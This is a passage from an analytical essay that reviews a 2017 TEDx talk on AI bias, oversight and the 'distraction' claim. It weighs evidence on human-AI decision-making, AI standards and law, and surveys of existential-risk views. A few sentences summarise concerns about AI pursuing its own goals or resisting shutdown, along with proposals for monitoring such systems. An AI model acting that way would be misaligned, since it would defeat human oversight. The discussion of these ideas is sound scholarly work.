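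A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone supports the first half of his argument. They pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI. This makes sense, because a reviewer improves on a machine only by knowing when to overrule it, and someone less accurate than the machine will often overrule it wrongly. *AI Consilium* (2026) also describes randomised medical trials in which doctors using GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. Stronger models will make it even harder for a reviewer to improve accuracy, although there may be other reasons to include one, such as having a person answerable for the decision.

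Haas also hopes for transparency, but the evidence on that is mixed. Explanations helped students see that the husky classifier relied on snow, but they help much less with single cases. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw pictures showing what the AI had looked at.

Chanda and colleagues tested a newer kind of explanation, the sources a language model cites for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw the model's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They scored about 64% and 65% on the two rates described earlier, so they were far from following the model blindly.

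The citations made the doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When the model was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so some may have rated it that way because they already found the answer convincing. Still, this may explain why the husky experiment turned out so differently. The students were judging a whole model with an obvious flaw, whereas a doctor with one patient sees a plausible source beside a plausible answer.

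Money and feedback seem to help people reject wrong AI answers. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. Pay helped less in a second 2026 study, in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy was 27% without AI, 9% with it, and 16% with both AI and a payment for accuracy. Immediate feedback may be more useful than pay, but judges and radiologists rarely get it. A missed cancer can take years to show up, and a judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

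### Standards and law

Haas's estimate that an international standard would take five years was good. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had just formed a committee on AI, run jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In 2022 the committee published a standard vocabulary for AI and a framework for describing machine learning systems. It published guidance on managing risk in early 2023, and that December it published ISO/IEC 42001, its first AI standard against which organisations can seek certification.

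ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, not products. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards, and keep auditing and improving how it manages AI. It sets no maximum error rate, does not require anyone to publish a formula, and is voluntary unless a law or a customer demands it. Of the things Haas asked for, it does most for accountability, at least inside the company, but it would give a defendant in Loomis's position no right of recourse.

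The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and courts, which covers most of Haas's examples. Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that a person can oversee them, interpret the output, and override or stop them. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though the trial in Pakistan is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here. Another article gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system, which is closer to the recourse Haas wanted.

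Haas argued for haste partly because the technology was so new. He said that the kind of controller used in cruise control had spent 30 years in chemical plants before it reached cars, while machine learning for driving had been in research only "since 2007". That date is almost two decades too late. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a neural network that had learned to steer a van from camera images. Haas may have been thinking of the 2007 Urban Challenge, a driverless car race organised by the American military's research agency. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because a method can spend decades in laboratories and still be new to public roads.

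Haas's forecast that AI would replace radiologists has not come true. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. Haas gave no date, and the software has improved a great deal since 2017, so he may yet be right. For now hospitals are hiring radiologists to work alongside it, so the mammography experiments matter more to patients than the prediction about jobs.

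## The distraction claim and other popular talks on AI

Haas's talk drew a large audience for a TEDx talk. It has more than a million views on YouTube, according to his undated SpeakerHub profile, which lists Brown as his current employer. In 2017, he told Motif that all the TEDxProvidence talks combined had 1.4 million views.

TED also publishes view counts on its own site, where *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, has about 6.2 million. TEDx talks usually get far fewer. *An Imminent Threat from Artificial Intelligence* (Gomez, 2020) has 121,027 views and *The Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (Deshmukh, 2019) has 11,706.

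Haas's million views aren't directly comparable with these numbers. TED and YouTube count plays differently, and many talks are on both. TED also promotes its main-stage talks on its own site, while people often find TEDx talks through YouTube's recommendations. A view also doesn't mean that someone watched to the end.

### Two kinds of warning

Most popular talks on AI are not warnings. VBQ Speakers' *The most popular TED Talks on Artificial Intelligence* lists the 25 talks with the most views on TED's site in August 2023. About half describe uses of AI in fields such as design, business and medicine. Maurice Conti's talk, which is one of these, had the most views (7.4 million), followed by Harris's.

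The talks that do warn fall roughly into two groups, one about superintelligence and one about systems already in use. Harris, in the first group, told his audience that "the gains we make in artificial intelligence could ultimately destroy us", a line Bates quotes in *Sam Harris’ TED Talk on Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2015 that people must give a superintelligent machine the right values from the start, because they can't count on keeping it contained. In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines that are unsure what people want and therefore let people switch them off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, said in 2023 that he expected a machine smarter than humanity to kill everyone, and called for an international ban on the largest training runs. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of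 deep learning, warned against AI that pursues goals of its own and proposed using a system without goals to monitor it.

These speakers are not worried about the robots in Haas's list of films. Harris said that armies of malicious robots were unlikely (Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*). He compared the danger to the way people treat ants, which they don't hate but destroy when the ants get in the way. Haas's opening is therefore a better response to fears based on *The Terminator* than to the argument Harris had made more than a year earlier. The two groups also share a premise. Yudkowsky's case depends partly on the claim that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and Haas says almost exactly the same about the husky classifier.

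Haas belongs to the second group, where much of his argument was already familiar. In June 2016 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a TED talk called *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*. She described the Loomis case, which Wisconsin's supreme court decided a few weeks later, and ProPublica's findings about COMPAS. She also said that people don't really understand what a machine learning system has learned, and that machines make mistakes no human would make. She asked for suspicion, accountability, auditing and transparency, and Haas proposed mostly the same remedies.

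The mathematician Cathy O'Neil also used ProPublica's investigation in her April 2017 TED talk, *The era of blind faith in big data must end*. Her main example was a secret formula for scoring schoolteachers, some of whom lost their jobs over scores that looked close to random. She thought people submitted to such formulas because they both trust and fear mathematics. Her remedy, more specific than anything in Haas's talk, was for auditors to check the data behind an algorithm, its definition of success, whom its errors hurt, and whether its results feed back into the next round of data.

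Haas added an account of the judge who receives the score. Tufekci and O'Neil explain why a formula might be unfair, but they spend less time on why a sensible judge would go along with it. Haas's answer (the heavy caseload, the approval from the IT department, the resemblance to a colleague) is the most original part of his talk, although judges follow scores less faithfully than he assumes. His picture of the husky with only the snow left visible also showed the audience what a machine had based its answer on, which made an abstract complaint about opacity easy to grasp. His call for recourse goes a little further than Tufekci's list, since a defendant can know how a score works and still have no way to challenge it.

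The contrast with killer robots was not new. Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind* summarises a 2016 TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, in which IBM software engineer Grady Booch argued that engineers would teach superintelligent machines human values and could always unplug them. He also called the worry a distraction from problems that computing was already causing. Haas's last line also had a close precedent in *Don't fear technology, fear yourself* (Anglero, 2017), a TEDx talk given in Norway two months earlier.

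A closer influence may have been Michael Littman, one of the two professors who ran the Brown initiative. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Be Realistic About AI*, Littman (2017) told a TEDxProvidence audience about the AI already in their everyday lives and discussed some of the myths about it. He gave the talk on 30 September, five weeks before Haas's, according to the initiative's website (HCRI). Haas organised the TEDxProvidence event and rehearsed most of its speakers, so he had very likely heard Littman's talk more than once. It has 17,091 views on TED's site. Haas's talk has far more, though the two counts come from different sites. The titles may be part of the reason, since Littman's is reassuring and Haas's is alarming.

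Later talks in this group followed the same formula. In 2019 Janelle Shane, a scientist who writes about AI's mistakes, argued that the danger is that machines will do exactly what people ask, not that they will rebel. One of her examples is better than the husky because nobody had planted the shortcut. A program trained to recognise a fish called a tench had learned to look for human fingers, because anglers were holding the fish in so many of the photographs. In 2023 the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni spoke about energy use, artists' rights and bias, and like Haas she called talk of existential risk a distraction.

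### How far off is superintelligence?

The distraction claim holds that superintelligence is far off, that worrying about it uses up attention, and that present harms matter more. Haas gives evidence only for the first of these, citing a robot that couldn't open a door.

That robot was a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. It was a poor example, because PR2s had been opening doors for years. In 2010 Wim Meeussen and colleagues at Willow Garage, the PR2's maker, published *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot*. Their robot drove around an ordinary office, opened the doors in its way and plugged itself into wall sockets to recharge. Haas may have meant only the robot at Brown, but then he was describing a limit of his laboratory's software rather than of robotics.

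A robot's ability to open doors is also a bad measure of AI's intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers find it easier to match adults on reasoning tests than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. AI has since developed in much that order. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected, and have contributed new results in theoretical physics.

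In 2017 Haas's view of the timing was close to his field's. Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey that year in which 352 AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within about 45 years. In 2023, the 2,778 researchers Grace's team surveyed collectively gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. Forecasts have shortened again since, and by late 2026 some leading researchers expected AI of that kind within a few years.

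Haas's statement that there was "a little bit of time" still holds, since nobody has built a superintelligence nine years later. But the inference he drew from it looks worse now. Harris had already objected to it in 2016, saying that the distance of the danger is no reason to put off thinking about it unless one knows how long the safety work will take. Haas's own complaint that standards were lagging behind the technology also implies that people should start on the rules before the machines arrive.

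### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

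The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12, when they should have fallen if attention to one risk came at the expense of the other. The smaller rise was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

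One result does weakly support Haas's claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which was larger and used the same question, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. So the distraction effect, if it exists in individuals, is small and hard to reproduce.

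But a person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, whereas a parliament has to divide limited time between them, and a foundation limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for political agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

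In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, and found little sign that it does. The supposed distraction happens because such talk brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a better explanation for the investment, and that executives had power over policy long before anyone listened to them on extinction. As for legislation, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

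The California example is a good one because it is the reverse of what the distraction claim predicts. The other evidence is less conclusive, since interest in AI ethics may have grown alongside interest in extinction but still grown less than it otherwise would have. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there can be some trade-off, for instance when a measure such as removing biased material from training data does little against the larger risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those larger risks and where Haas once volunteered.

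Haas's own talk is a small counterexample to the distraction claim. He got his audience's attention with killer robots and then used it to discuss a sentencing program in Wisconsin. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) quotes an interviewee who said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it comes with vivid stories, though the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Risk scores are harder to talk about because they lack such stories, and Haas dealt with that problem by borrowing one.

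### What one talk can do to an audience

A live talk is a stronger stimulus than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, almost as long as Haas's talk. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after, and 89 of the roughly 180 who came answered both times.

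Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of them raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest kept it where it was. The effect depended heavily on how much people had heard before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
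|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. This is slightly worrying whichever side one is on, because an hour of discussion is little basis for confidence about human extinction. The same worry applies to talks like Haas's, since most of his audience had no way of knowing that the husky experiment was rigged.

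The survey has serious limits. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (96% did afterwards). In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have been less impressed than those who stayed for the second. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, had no comparison group, and didn't check whether the change lasted even a week. One of the two was also the speaker. They asked nothing about present harms, so the survey can't show whether the audience came to care less about those harms.

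### Which harms should come first?

One can argue for putting present harms first without claiming that superintelligence is impossible. Present harms have victims who can describe what happened to them, and many have known remedies. A legislature could order the maker of COMPAS next month to publish the tool's weights, and see within a year or two whether that helped. Nobody can test a remedy for superintelligence that way. Another argument concerns who benefits from talk of an all-powerful machine. According to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, such talk encourages investment, fuels a race between countries and leaves a narrow group of executives to define the problem.

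Work on AI's present harms may also reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse through its effects on society and politics. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, very close to Haas's closing line, that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and believing the hype. On this view, people have good reason to correct those failings anyway, so they need not devote many resources to scenarios of machines taking over.

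Swoboda and colleagues answer that correcting human failings doesn't rule out studying the scenarios, and may require it, because someone has to work out which failings would be fatal. They add that if every bad outcome counts as human failing, the argument becomes trivially true and no longer useful. The same applies to Haas's line "The only thing we need to fear is ourselves", which would be equally true of nuclear weapons but gives no guidance on how to store them.

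*Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), is the best reply to the *Nature* editorial. Price starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His crude benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. A technology that could end the species should be at least that safe. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, which is half a million times higher. The comparison is loose, since one figure is per flight and the other covers the whole future of AI, and the researchers were guessing. But even if their estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above the benchmark.

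Price considers the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything, given a frightening enough story. He replies that this would be a problem only if the estimated probabilities were tiny, and that here they aren't. He also thinks the choice between near and distant risks is false, since the same institutions will have to regulate both.

His argument refutes outright dismissal of the risk, but it doesn't show how to divide the money. That depends on how much good the next dollar would do in each place, and a small but certain benefit to defendants can reasonably compete with an uncertain reduction in a huge risk. The argument does little damage to Haas's position, because "a little bit of a distraction" falls well short of dismissal. Still, the ranking is the weakest part of Haas's talk, because his only argument for it is the robot and the door.

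### Haas since 2017

Haas's later interviews suggest that he has changed his mind about the timing. The evidence is mostly hosts' notes, so the wording may not always be his. In 2020 he was still at Brown and talking about jobs. The notes to The State of The Universe's *Artificial Intelligence Should Scare You!* (2020) mention automation replacing workers in nearly every sector and the possibility that AI could prove "a very real threat" within the decade. According to the speakers' bureau Robinson Speakers, he predicted that automation would eliminate 400 million jobs in ten years, and used the same line about the price of electricity as in the talk. He also expected the next breakthrough to come from variants of POMDPs, a mathematical method for choosing actions when a machine can't observe everything it needs to know, but it came from language models.

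By October 2025 Haas sounded quite different. According to the notes for SmolderAI's *Robotics + AI That Works* (2025), he disagreed with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a well-known sceptic about humanoid robots, and said that AI capable enough to make them practical was "moments" away. He compared the present to the years between 1900 and 1913, when cars replaced horses on New York's streets. In 2017 he had hoped for new jobs working alongside AI, but he now expected AI and robots to outdo people at most mental and physical work, and thought societies might need a basic income to get through the change.

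Haas had mentioned armed drones at the start of his TEDx talk, and he now wanted treaties to treat weapons that hunt and kill without human control much as they treat chemical weapons. He also spoke of alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He hadn't mentioned it in 2017, and it is the central concern of Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky.

Haas has not come to agree with them entirely. In Machine Minds' *The Coming Shift to Lightweight AI and Global Automation*, an interview he gave after leaving his job with the state of Massachusetts, he describes the looming crisis as robots with insecure software that attackers can take over. He told SmolderAI that whether AI brings abundance or dystopia depends on policy and culture, much as he had said at TEDxDirigo. But one of the dystopias he described to SmolderAI was an authoritarian government that uses AI surveillance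 to stay in power for centuries. Philosophers such as Toby Ord count a dystopia with no way out as an existential risk, alongside extinction. Haas had come to fear something on nearly that scale, although in his scenario people still control the machines.
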